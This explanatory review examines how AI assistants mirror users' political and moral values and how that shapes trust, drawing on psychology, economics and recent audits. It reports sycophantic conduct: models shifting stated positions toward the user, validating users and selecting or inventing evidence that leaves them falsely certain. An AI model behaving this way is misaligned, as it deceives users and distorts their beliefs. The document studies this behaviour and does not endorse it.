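# Agreement and Value Mirroring as Manipulation of Similarity-Based Trust in AI

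## What are similarity-based trust and value mirroring?

Similarity-based trust is trust in another party because they seem to share one's values, opinions or group. Value mirroring is expressing the same values, or using the same moral language, as the person one is dealing with. When people ask an AI chatbot moral or political questions, it can express their own values back to them, and they may trust it more as a result, whatever the reason for the match. Psychologists have studied how similarity affects liking since the early 1960s, and how it affects trust in institutions since the 1990s. Research on AI systems that adapt their political answers to the user is only a few years old.

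*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who differed only in their political views. In the conversations about Catalan independence, one user calls secession a disaster and wants Catalonia to stay in Spain, while another thinks it is a nation and should have its own state. Both ask whether Catalonia should be independent, then press twice for a straight answer. One of the systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash, took a position in about two thirds of its answers, and that position shifted toward the user's. On a scale from 0 (union with Spain) to 10 (independence), its answer moved 2.25 points for each step along a five-level range of user opinion, or about nine points between the firmest unionist and the firmest separatist. The users were scripted, so the experiment didn't measure how people react to such answers. But a real unionist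 and a real separatist could each have concluded that the assistant was on their side, and neither would have seen the other's conversation.

An assistant of this kind consists of a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, and the developer's standing instructions and filters. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. The assistant can learn a user's views from the user's statements, earlier conversation, or a memory profile, which is a stored summary of the user that the product adds to later chats.

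Some of these signals are indirect. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separate a stated opinion from an identity label, such as a profile that places the user among religious conservatives. A model given only the label has to guess what such a person thinks. Vocabulary can also suggest a user's views. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, use the contrast between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Ordinary use can reveal a user's politics too. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, mostly for coursework and everyday matters. The researchers then had two models guess each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses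 as somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 percent.

### Trust, trustworthiness and perceived similarity

Trust is the attitude of relying on someone or something. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that warrant that reliance. People trust a convincing swindler who lacks these qualities, and they may not trust a competent doctor who has them but is brusque.

In their work on how people judge risks, Eiser and White use the example of a weather forecast. Someone planning a walk in April doesn't know whether it will rain, so they turn to a person who they believe knows more than they do and is motivated to tell them the truth. The next day's weather will show whether the forecaster was any good. Advice on abortion law or a quarrel with a brother can't be checked so quickly, so people have to look for other signs that they can trust the adviser.

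Similarity is one reason people trust others. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) distinguish trust based on reliability from trust based on values and preferences. In their example, a client who cares more about a building's cost than its looks trusts an architect because the architect has the same priority. The client is using a similarity heuristic, which means taking similarity to oneself as a sign of trustworthiness. This mental shortcut is sound in some cases but not others.

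The shortcut depends on perceived value similarity, which is how closely a person thinks another party's values match their own, whereas actual value similarity is how closely they do match. In *Are we on the same page?*, Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024) measured people's own values and, separately, the values those people saw in three institutions in the Dutch energy sector. People felt more similar to an institution, and trusted it more, when they thought it cared about nature more than they did, and when they expected it to be less selfish than they were. The feeling of similarity therefore did not quite peak where the two sets of values were equal. This suggests that a party can seem to share someone's values by resembling the person they would like to be.

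Mehrotra and colleagues found the same gap with artificial agents. Their 89 participants filled in a standard questionnaire used to rank ten basic values. The experimenters then designed five agents for each participant. The first gave advice in line with the participant's top two values, the second in line with the third and fourth, and so on. All five advised on entering a building to free a hostage. Participants rated the second agent as closer to their own values than the first, even though the first was designed to be the closest match.

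### Byrne's experiments on similarity and liking

The standard experiments on similarity and liking come from the American psychologist Donn Byrne, who published an influential article on the subject in 1961. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes. Later the experimenter showed them a stranger's answers and asked how much they liked this person. The stranger did not exist, and the experimenter had made up the answers to match the participant's on a chosen share of the items.

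Liking rose in a straight line with the share of agreement. Byrne and Nelson put the line at

Y = 5.44X + 6.62

where X is the proportion of attitudes in common and Y is a liking score that runs from 2 to 14. A stranger who agrees on nothing scores 6.62, one who agrees on half the items 9.34, and one who agrees on everything 12.06. Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, varied the way in which participants encountered the stranger and again found a straight line. Theirs was steeper and started lower. They thought this might be because participants in their study met the stranger's answers much sooner after giving their own.

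Byrne's "law of attraction" treats agreement as a reward and holds that people like someone more when a larger share of that person's responses to them are rewarding. It is less clear why agreement is rewarding. Condon (1977), in *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity–Attraction Relationship*, found that people infer from shared attitudes that a stranger would think well of them, and they like the stranger in return. Other explanations are that agreement reassures people that they are right or makes the other person easier to predict. An Association for Psychological Science piece on Byrne's career describes the mechanism as still debatable. The effect of similarity on liking is also markedly stronger among North Americans than among Japanese people.

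All this concerns liking, and people can like someone they wouldn't rely on. One experiment in the same tradition comes closer to trust. Participants watched a stranger perform a task, and the experimenters kept the performance identical every time. Sharing more attitudes with the stranger on other matters led participants to rate the performance more favourably.

### Shared values and trust in institutions

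Most people cannot judge whether the operators of a nuclear plant are competent, and few have the time to learn. The risk researchers Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in a 1995 book that people in this position base their trust on an easier question: do the operators seem to care about the things that I think matter here? This theory is called salient value similarity. "Salient" values are the ones a person thinks are at stake in a given case, so someone might trust an agency on pesticides but distrust it on land use.

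In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000), Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth tested the theory by surveying students at the University of Zürich. They defined social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public health (definition from the archival research project InterPARES Trust's collection). In their model, shared values produce social trust, which makes people see more benefit and less risk in a technology. The model fitted the students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

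A second result supports the role of trust in this chain. People who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it, and this correlation weakened once trust was held constant, as it should if trust influences both judgments. The order of the chain is less certain because the survey measured values, trust and perceived risk at the same time. A student who already liked nuclear power may have credited its operators with good values for that reason.

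Trust also seems to matter most when people know little about a subject. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of hazards*, questioned 91 American students about a range of hazards. The students' trust in the authorities correlated with the risks and benefits they perceived for hazards they knew little about, but not for hazards they knew well. People often ask an AI assistant a question because they know little about the subject.

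### Four ways for an assistant to seem like-minded

An assistant can give the impression of shared values by doing any of four things:

- It can agree with a claim. A user writes that rent control keeps cities affordable, and the assistant answers that it does.
- It can validate an action. A user who skipped a sister's wedding over an old quarrel asks whether that was wrong, and the assistant answers that it was a healthy boundary.
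- It can adopt a political viewpoint. Asked to explain a bill on tenants' rights, it describes families facing eviction to one user and owners losing control of their property to another, and endorses neither side.
- It can reuse the user's moral language. A user who writes about loyalty and duty gets a case for national service built on loyalty and duty, and a user who writes about fairness gets the same case built on fairness.

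An assistant can mirror a user's values without agreeing with the user, for example by using the user's own moral vocabulary to tell them that their plan is bad.

Researchers use several names for these behaviours. The most common is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating users because it pleases them, not because the matter warrants it. Jain and colleagues use "agreement sycophancy" for excessive flattery or affirmation and "perspective sycophancy" for excessive mirroring of a viewpoint. To measure agreement sycophancy, they adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the narrator was at fault. To measure perspective sycophancy, they asked student participants how closely short explanations of government policy reflected their own politics.

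The results give some reason to treat agreement and value mirroring as separate behaviours. In some models, validation rose when the researchers added long conversations unrelated to the user, but explanations shifted towards a student's politics only when the model inferred those politics fairly accurately.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues use "ideological mimicry" to describe a model shifting its political position towards the one that the user's wording or background suggests. They based the term on "moral mimicry", which Simmons introduced in 2023 to describe models giving liberal or conservative moral reasons depending on the identity named in the prompt. Value mirroring is a broader term, and it is more neutral because it does not imply that the mirroring is excessive.

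### Fixed and fitted agreement

The same agreeable answer can be either fixed or fitted to the user. Agreement is fixed if the assistant would have given the same answer to a user with the opposite view, and fitted if its answer would have shifted towards that user's view. Let s(t, u) be the position that an assistant takes on topic t when talking to user u, and let u′ be a user with the opposite opinion on t. Agreement with u is fixed when s(t, u) = s(t, u′), and fitted to the extent that each position leans towards the view of the user who received it.

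The definition depends on how the system would answer a user with opposite views, which the user can't see in a single chat. The user sees only surface agreement, meaning that the answer matches their belief, and can't tell from this what guides the system. Finding out more requires a reversal test, which gives the system the same question from users with opposite views and checks whether its position changes. The Catalan scripts are a test of this kind.

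Timoneda's results show that one system can hold a fixed position on one topic and fit its answers to the user on another. On climate change, where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 9.98 out of 10 with strong sceptics and 10 with users who fully accepted the science. Its answer was almost the same for both groups, so its agreement with the second group was fixed. On abortion, where 10 means legal in all cases, the same model averaged 8.40 with strong liberals, 4.82 with strong conservatives and 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing. Its answer depended on the user, but the fitting was partial because the conservatives got a compromise rather than their own view.

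Average scores can hide value mirroring. Timoneda points out that a system that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each group already believes can both average 5.

Tailoring an answer to the user is sometimes harmless. All six systems in Timoneda's study leaned towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas wants vegetarian ones. Tailoring matters more when someone takes the agreement as a sign of the assistant's values or as support for their own opinion.

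Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found both kinds of agreement in one set of data. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ sharply, and changed only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That figure rose to 85 to 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Both askers could have felt that the models shared their views, but most of the agreement with the progressive was there before any introduction, while much of the agreement with the conservative appeared only after it.

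Even the first kind may be less fixed than it looks. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the person gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, and when asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence of what drives its answers. Still, they think it likely that the models were adapting to a presumed academic, in which case some of the apparently fixed agreement with progressives was also fitted to the asker. A neutral baseline is hard to find because any wording of a question may suggest some kind of asker.

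## When is shared value a good reason to trust?

Suppose a village is about to vote on a bypass, and a voter who hasn't read the plans asks a neighbour who has. Both care more about the woodland on the route than about shorter journeys, which gives the voter two reasons to rely on the neighbour's advice. The neighbour has little to gain by misleading someone who wants the same outcome, and will have weighed the woodland against journey times much as the voter would. Someone who cared mostly about journey times could be just as honest and well informed, but their advice to vote yes would still be wrong for this voter.

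Neither reason makes the neighbour any better at reading a traffic forecast. Psychologists who study how people assess what others tell them distinguish a source's competence (how likely it is to have accurate information) from its benevolence (how far it is guided by the listener's interests). Shared values bear most directly on benevolence. According to the theory of salient value similarity, people trust on this basis, and philosophers have argued over whether they should.

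### Trusting one's own side

In *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, Rini (2017) argued that it can be reasonable to give extra credence to co-partisans, people who support the same party. Rini's premise is that a person's party reflects their values, at least roughly. If I learn that someone supports my party, I learn that they tend to get moral and political questions right by my standards. That gives me reason to trust them more than a stranger on those questions. Rini extends this to some factual claims, because a co-partisan is likely to have better judgment, again by my standards, about which information matters politically.

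Worsnip objected to the second step, arguing that someone can be good at spotting which claims would be important if true and still be bad at telling which ones are true. Levy answered that many factual questions in politics are partly about values, so a conservative could reasonably suspect that a liberal's commitments distort their reading of the evidence on climate change.

Van Doorn (2024), in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, gives two further reasons why shared values can indicate competence. First, for a voter who wants universal healthcare but can't assess rival plans for funding prescription drugs, the better plan is the one that serves solidarity and fairness, and an expert who shares those values is more likely to recommend it. Second, people with similar values often occupy similar positions in society and learn things there that outsiders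 don't. A legislator from a working-class community, for example, may know about problems that colleagues have never encountered.

Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, accepts that co-partisanship is some evidence of both competence and benevolence, but argues that people often give it too much weight. For example, a conservative might hear the television host Tucker Carlson and the government scientist Anthony Fauci disagree about the safety of a vaccine. Even if they think Fauci is biased against Republicans, they know that he has the relevant training and Carlson has none. Millar thinks this difference in competence outweighs the difference in benevolence.

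Millar also points out that Fauci was speaking to the whole country and couldn't have misled Republicans without misleading Democrats too. A speaker's ill will is a serious danger mainly when they can tailor the message to the listener. An AI assistant in a private chat can tailor its answers to each user, so its users need evidence about its motives more than the audience of a public speech does. Tailoring also makes it easy for the assistant to seem well-motivated.

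Woodard argues in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* that people more often take their values from their party than choose a party because it shares their values. Van Doorn cites figures from Levendusky on people whose position on an issue didn't match their party's. In 53 percent of the cases Levendusky examined, people changed their position to match their party, and in only 28 percent did they change their party to match their position. Joshi points out in *An Epistemic Challenge for Modern Partisanship* that the two American parties disagree about many issues that have no logical connection. Someone who follows the party line on all of them has to suppose that the other side is reliably wrong on every one, and it is hard to find a plausible psychological reason why it would be.

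If Woodard is right, a voter's values may match a party's only because the voter has been listening to the party. A mirroring assistant instead copies the user's values, but that match is also poor evidence about the assistant. Shared values are a better reason for trust when each side arrived at them independently.

### Why a rational audience rewards agreement

Even unbiased people can think better of a source because it agrees with them. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro model an audience that reasons perfectly but doesn't know how good a newspaper is. A good newspaper finds out the truth and reports it, while an ordinary one has less reliable information. If the audience already has some idea of the truth, a report that fits this idea is more likely to have come from a good newspaper.

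For example, a reader might be 80 percent sure that a new tax will cost jobs, and think a newspaper is equally likely to be good (always right) or ordinary (right 60 percent of the time). The reader should then expect a good newspaper to report job losses with probability 0.8, and an ordinary one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the newspaper reports job losses, the reader's probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56), or about 0.59. If it reports that the tax will cost no jobs, that probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.44), or about 0.31.

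The reader has made no mistake, but an ordinary newspaper that wants a good reputation will respond by slanting its reports towards what its readers already believe, and they will learn less from it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this slant shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth from another source, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it. The first check is seldom available for value questions.

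### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to an adviser whose values are unknown. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.5 probability that an adviser shares their values. The adviser may either answer value questions from its own standpoint or mirror the user. If it answers independently, it agrees with the user with probability 0.9 when it shares their values and 0.3 when it doesn't. If it mirrors, it agrees with probability 0.95 whatever its values are.

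The calculation makes two independence assumptions. First, whether an adviser mirrors the user doesn't depend on whether it shares the user's values. Second, among advisers of a given kind, an adviser's answer to one question doesn't affect the chance that it agrees with the user on the next.

If the user can rule out mirroring, one agreement raises the probability of shared values to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

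Now suppose there is an even chance that the adviser mirrors. An adviser that shares the user's values then agrees with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925, and one that doesn't agrees with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625. The prior of 0.5 cancels, so one agreement gives

0.925 / (0.925 + 0.625) ≈ 0.60

An adviser that isn't mirroring agrees five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 if it shares the user's values and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 if it doesn't. After five agreements, the probability of shared values is therefore 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.002), or about 0.996. An adviser that is mirroring agrees five times in a row with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, whatever its values. With an even chance of mirroring, five agreements have probability 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.774 ≈ 0.682 if the adviser shares the user's values and 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.774 ≈ 0.388 if it doesn't. The probability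 of shared values is then 0.682 / (0.682 + 0.388), or about 0.64.

Five agreements also raise the probability that the adviser is mirroring from 0.5 to about 0.72. A mirroring adviser agrees five times with probability 0.774. An independent adviser, whose values are equally likely to match the user's or not, does so with probability (0.590 + 0.002) / 2 ≈ 0.296. The probability of mirroring is therefore 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.296). If the adviser had instead disagreed at the outset, the probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11, because a mirroring adviser disagrees only 5 percent of the time and an independent one 40 percent on average.

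| What the user has seen | Shared values, if mirroring is impossible | Shared values, if mirroring has an even chance | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One agreement | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Five agreements | 0.996 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Twenty agreements | above 0.999 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| One disagreement | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Four agreements and one disagreement | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

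When an adviser may be mirroring the user, more agreement eventually makes it less likely that they share values. The probability that they do peaks at about 0.64 after three agreements, then falls back towards 0.5, because a longer unbroken run is stronger evidence of mirroring. An adviser that agrees four times out of five is more likely to share the user's values, with a probability of 0.70, than one that agrees every time.

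Agreement is evidence of shared values only to the extent that an adviser with different values would be less likely to agree. An independent adviser, whose agreement is fixed in the terms used earlier, is three times as likely to agree if it shares the user's values (a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.3). A mirroring adviser, whose agreement is fitted, is equally likely to agree either way.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If the chance of mirroring were only 10 percent, five agreements would give 0.88, well above 0.64 but still well below 0.996. The second independence assumption is also generous, because opinions on value questions tend to go together. Someone who agrees with the user about abortion is more likely to agree about assisted dying as well. Five agreements on related questions are therefore weaker evidence than five on unrelated ones,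 and even an adviser known to be independent would deserve less confidence than 0.996.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and yes men

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that an informed party can convey more to a decision-maker when their interests are closer, and nothing when their interests are too far apart. This is why the neighbour's advice about the bypass is useful.

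But cheap talk can't show that two people's interests are close when someone with different interests would also gain by saying so. Both a friend of the wood and the developer's agent would say "I care about the wood too." A costly signal can tell them apart if it is too expensive for the agent to imitate. A neighbour who turned down the developer's offer for a field on the route has given better evidence of caring about the wood than one who only talks about it.

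An adviser who wants to please risks losing the user's goodwill by disagreeing. That is why one disagreement was such strong evidence against mirroring in the worked example. Disagreement would be weaker evidence if advisers learned to stage it over small matters, where they would risk little goodwill.

Even an adviser that really shares most of the user's values may slant its advice. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, modelled an adviser that shares the decision-maker's preferences except that it gives no weight to the value of the decision-maker's outside option. For example, a shop assistant might want a customer to have the most suitable laptop but not care what the customer could gain by buying none. Under some conditions, such an adviser recommends whichever option looks better to the decision-maker, because a different recommendation might be rejected, even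 when both of them would be better off with another option.

A closer parallel to mirroring is found in the workplace. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that want workers to put effort into finding things out but have no objective measure of the result, so they pay according to a supervisor's subjective judgment. If the supervisor judges a report partly by whether it fits their own opinion, the worker does better by reporting what the supervisor already thinks. Even a worker who isn't servile has this incentive, because it comes from the way the firm rewards effort. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

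Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a suitably designed contract can lead a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully, disputing the view that firms have to choose between the two. Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem in preference training, where people, or a model of their judgments, rate the assistant's answers. If raters prefer answers that match their own opinions, the training rewards agreement.

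### Selected evidence and false confidence

An adviser can also choose evidence, such as examples, studies or news stories, to suit the user. Two formal analyses from 2026 examine how this affects a user who reasons correctly but misunderstands where the evidence comes from.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who has seen some initial data and holds several hypotheses with different probabilities. The user picks one at random, weighted by probability, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with data drawn from the world, and over many rounds the user would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot replies with data that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats this data as evidence about the world and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

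Batista and Griffiths proved that users' updated probabilities, averaged over the hypotheses they might pick and the data they might get back, equal their starting probabilities. Individual users still grow steadily more confident. Suppose each of a hundred users gives one explanation of an event a 60 percent probability and its only rival 40 percent. After long conversations, about 60 of them will be nearly certain of the first explanation and about 40 of the second, regardless of which is true.

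Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one told to disconfirm them. A third chatbot showed random even numbers, a fourth was told to flatter the participant, and a fifth was told only to run the game.

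Of the participants given random sequences, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent of those using the chatbot with no special instructions. The chatbot users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, while the random group's fell by 56.8 points. On both measures, the uninstructed chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot told to confirm guesses. Deliberately disconfirming guesses had a less clear benefit. In that group, 14.1 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent in the confirming group, a difference that could be due to chance.

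The uninstructed chatbot could have produced these results without trying to please. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a person's guess as a request for an example that supported it. People also had nothing at stake in the puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether moral and political beliefs would be affected in the same way.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations and gave the user a chance to become suspicious. The user begins undecided between two possibilities, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot considers two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic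 one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each rate, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false possibility.

An impartial chatbot almost never misled users, but one that was always sycophantic misled half of the users who took it to be impartial. They received no real information about the world and ended up sure of whichever opinion they had voiced first. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its answers misled users more often than an impartial one, because it could choose which true evidence to mention.

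Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot might behave, so the user had to infer only its rate of sycophancy from the conversation. These informed users were misled far less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10 and 50 percent. From 60 percent upwards, the danger declined because the sycophancy became easy to detect. In the worked example, unbroken agreement likewise reveals that an adviser is mirroring.

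Informed users lost some of this protection when the chatbot could report only true evidence. Their risk kept rising with the rate of sycophancy, and the truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications.

The absolute risk for informed users is small. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts undecided and understands the chatbot correctly can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots. Real users may also be at greater risk than the simulated ones, who knew exactly what a sycophantic chatbot would do and made no errors in reasoning.

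## Do people trust an AI more when it shares their views?

When a chatbot adapts to its user, the user may trust it more because they value the shared opinion, but also because they enjoy the approval or feel understood. Researchers can separate similarity from flattery by fixing the chatbot's position before the participant says anything. If a chatbot always argues for higher taxes on the rich, for example, and participants who agree trust it more than those who disagree, the reason can't be that it changed its view to suit them.

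Some experimenters assign the system a stance at random. Others measure each participant's values first, then write advice that fits or contradicts those values. Either way, the system keeps the same position whatever the participant says, unlike in experiments on fitted agreement.

### The hostage experiment

Mehrotra and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, using the five agents that advised on freeing a hostage. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they differed only in the values they added. For example, an agent built around security and self-direction told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but left the choice of equipment and tactics open. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

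These similarity ratings didn't follow the order the researchers had designed, so the researchers dropped their five categories and compared similarity ratings directly with trust ratings. Participants placed more trust in the agents they rated as more similar. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orderings. In a simple regression, similarity ratings accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in trust. When asked which agent they would take into the building, more than 72 percent of participants chose the one they had rated highest on both similarity and trust. Some cited shared values, while others said the agent's advice was more balanced.

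The result is only a correlation between two opinions about the same agent, given one after the other. A participant who found an agent's advice sensible may have concluded from this both that it had good values and that it was trustworthy. The Zürich survey on nuclear power and pesticides also left unclear which judgment came first.

### Assigned opinions and personalities

A larger experiment avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot's opinion at random. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant answered four questions about one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a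 GPT-5 chat model instructed to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and answered the four questions again. The trust score came from three statements: that they were confident in the chatbot, that it was reliable and that they could trust it.

Participants trusted the chatbot more when it shared their opinion. For each point by which a participant's own opinion was more favourable, trust on a five-point scale rose by 0.29 points when the chatbot argued in favour and fell by 0.24 points when it argued against. The paper reports these figures as correlations (r = 0.29 and r = −0.24), but they match the slopes in its regression table. The standardised effect, which is easier to compare with a correlation, was 0.22.

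The regression table also makes it possible to calculate what the model predicts for people with moderately strong opinions, one point above or below neutral on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Participant's opinion | Chatbot's side | Predicted trust (1 to 5) | Predicted shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| In favour | Against | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| Against | In favour | 3.08 | 0.38 |
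| Against | Against | 3.67 | 0.11 |

Participants trusted a like-minded chatbot about half a point more than an opposed one. That is roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. Because the chatbot's side was assigned at random, its stance caused the difference, not some trait that like-minded participants happened to share.

Participants also rated the like-minded chatbot as warmer, more satisfying and more competent. The competence result is surprising because the same model argued both sides. Shared values are mainly evidence that an adviser means well, but these participants also saw agreement as a sign of intelligence and capability.

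Eder and colleagues found that matching a chatbot's personality to the user's did not increase trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extrovert chatbot equally, but introverts trusted the introvert chatbot less than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. People may also have grown used to outgoing assistants and treat them as the default. The study covered only extroversion, so similarity in other traits could still matter.

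The extra trust may partly be a response to approval, a kind of validation that the design doesn't rule out. In two sample conversations about hate speech that Eder and colleagues printed, the like-minded chatbot replied to the participant's points with "Exactly!", "Absolutely!" and "I'm with you!", while the opposed one objected politely. Some of this enthusiasm came from the like-minded chatbot's instructions to be extroverted. But any chatbot that argues for a participant's side will tend to approve of what they say, even if it never adapts its position.

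### Persuasive allies and effective opponents

Participants in Eder and colleagues' study also found the like-minded chatbot more convincing, but their opinions shifted more after a conversation with an opposed one. As the table shows, people who already leaned toward the chatbot's position moved by 0.11 points or less, while those who leaned against it moved by more than 0.3.

An AI that already agrees with someone has less room to shift their opinion. Eder and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because only 3 percent of participants started at the end of the scale. They think that language models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them, and that people are poor judges of whether an AI has influenced them.

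Some of the difference could also be a statistical artefact. When people answer the same questions twice, those with extreme first answers tend to give less extreme second ones, even if nothing happens in between. This drift towards the middle would look like persuasion among people who had opposed the chatbot, and like resistance among those who had agreed with it. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there is no control group for estimating the drift. The average effect is more certain. Among people who began with neutral opinions, those who talked to the chatbot in favour ended about 0.4 points higher than those who talked to the one against.

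This result complicates the worry that similarity makes an AI more influential. In a single short conversation, participants put more trust in the chatbot that changed their minds less. Trust could still increase an AI's influence in other ways. For example, people might return to a like-minded assistant and later accept its advice on questions where they have no opinion.

### Political fit

Eder and colleagues chose topics on which people could disagree without strong party loyalties. The five studies in *When AI is (not) in your camp* examined ideology directly, with 3,293 participants from the United States and Germany. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In three of the studies, conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more and liberals trusted liberal chatbots more. Statistical analysis suggested that this was because participants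 saw the chatbot as ideologically similar to themselves.

Two other studies tested this explanation by manipulating similarity, and found that it raised both trust and the intention to use the chatbot. This is better evidence than Mehrotra and colleagues' correlation because the experimenters set the similarity, so participants' trust could not have caused it.

In the last study, participants made a real decision about donating to charity after a chatbot gave a recommendation. The recommendation influenced people who did not know the charity, which fits Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding that trust in authorities matters most for hazards people know little about. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and looking at subgroups after the fact often turns up chance results. The finding also doesn't show an effect of political fit, which would require people to follow a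 like-minded chatbot more than an opposed one.

Similarity has a weaker effect when the system has no declared politics. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 804 people read short stories about a pattern-detecting system. In one story, a bank's system flags a loan manager who rejects mortgage applications from same-sex couples unusually often, a verdict that suits liberal concerns. In another, a court's system flags a judge who rules against polluting companies unusually often, which suits conservative concerns. In both stories, the system only reports a statistical anomaly.

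In all three experiments, participants were more willing to act on a verdict that suited their politics. The results for trust were less consistent. A match between the verdict and the participant's beliefs had a standardised effect on trust of 0.13 in the first experiment, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 0.20 in the second. In the third, the effect was 0.12 for stories about LGBTQ+ rights and only 0.04 for those about the environment. Believing that AI is useful in general predicted trust more strongly than the match did in that experiment, with effects of 0.26 and 0.23.

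These systems did not describe their values or hold conversations. A reader could welcome an investigation of the loan manager without concluding that the software cared about gay rights, so it makes sense that the match affected support for the outcome more reliably than trust in the system.

### Shared values with an AI and with a person

If people don't think an AI has values, shared values should matter less with an AI adviser than with a human one. *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) tested this in two experiments with young adults in China.

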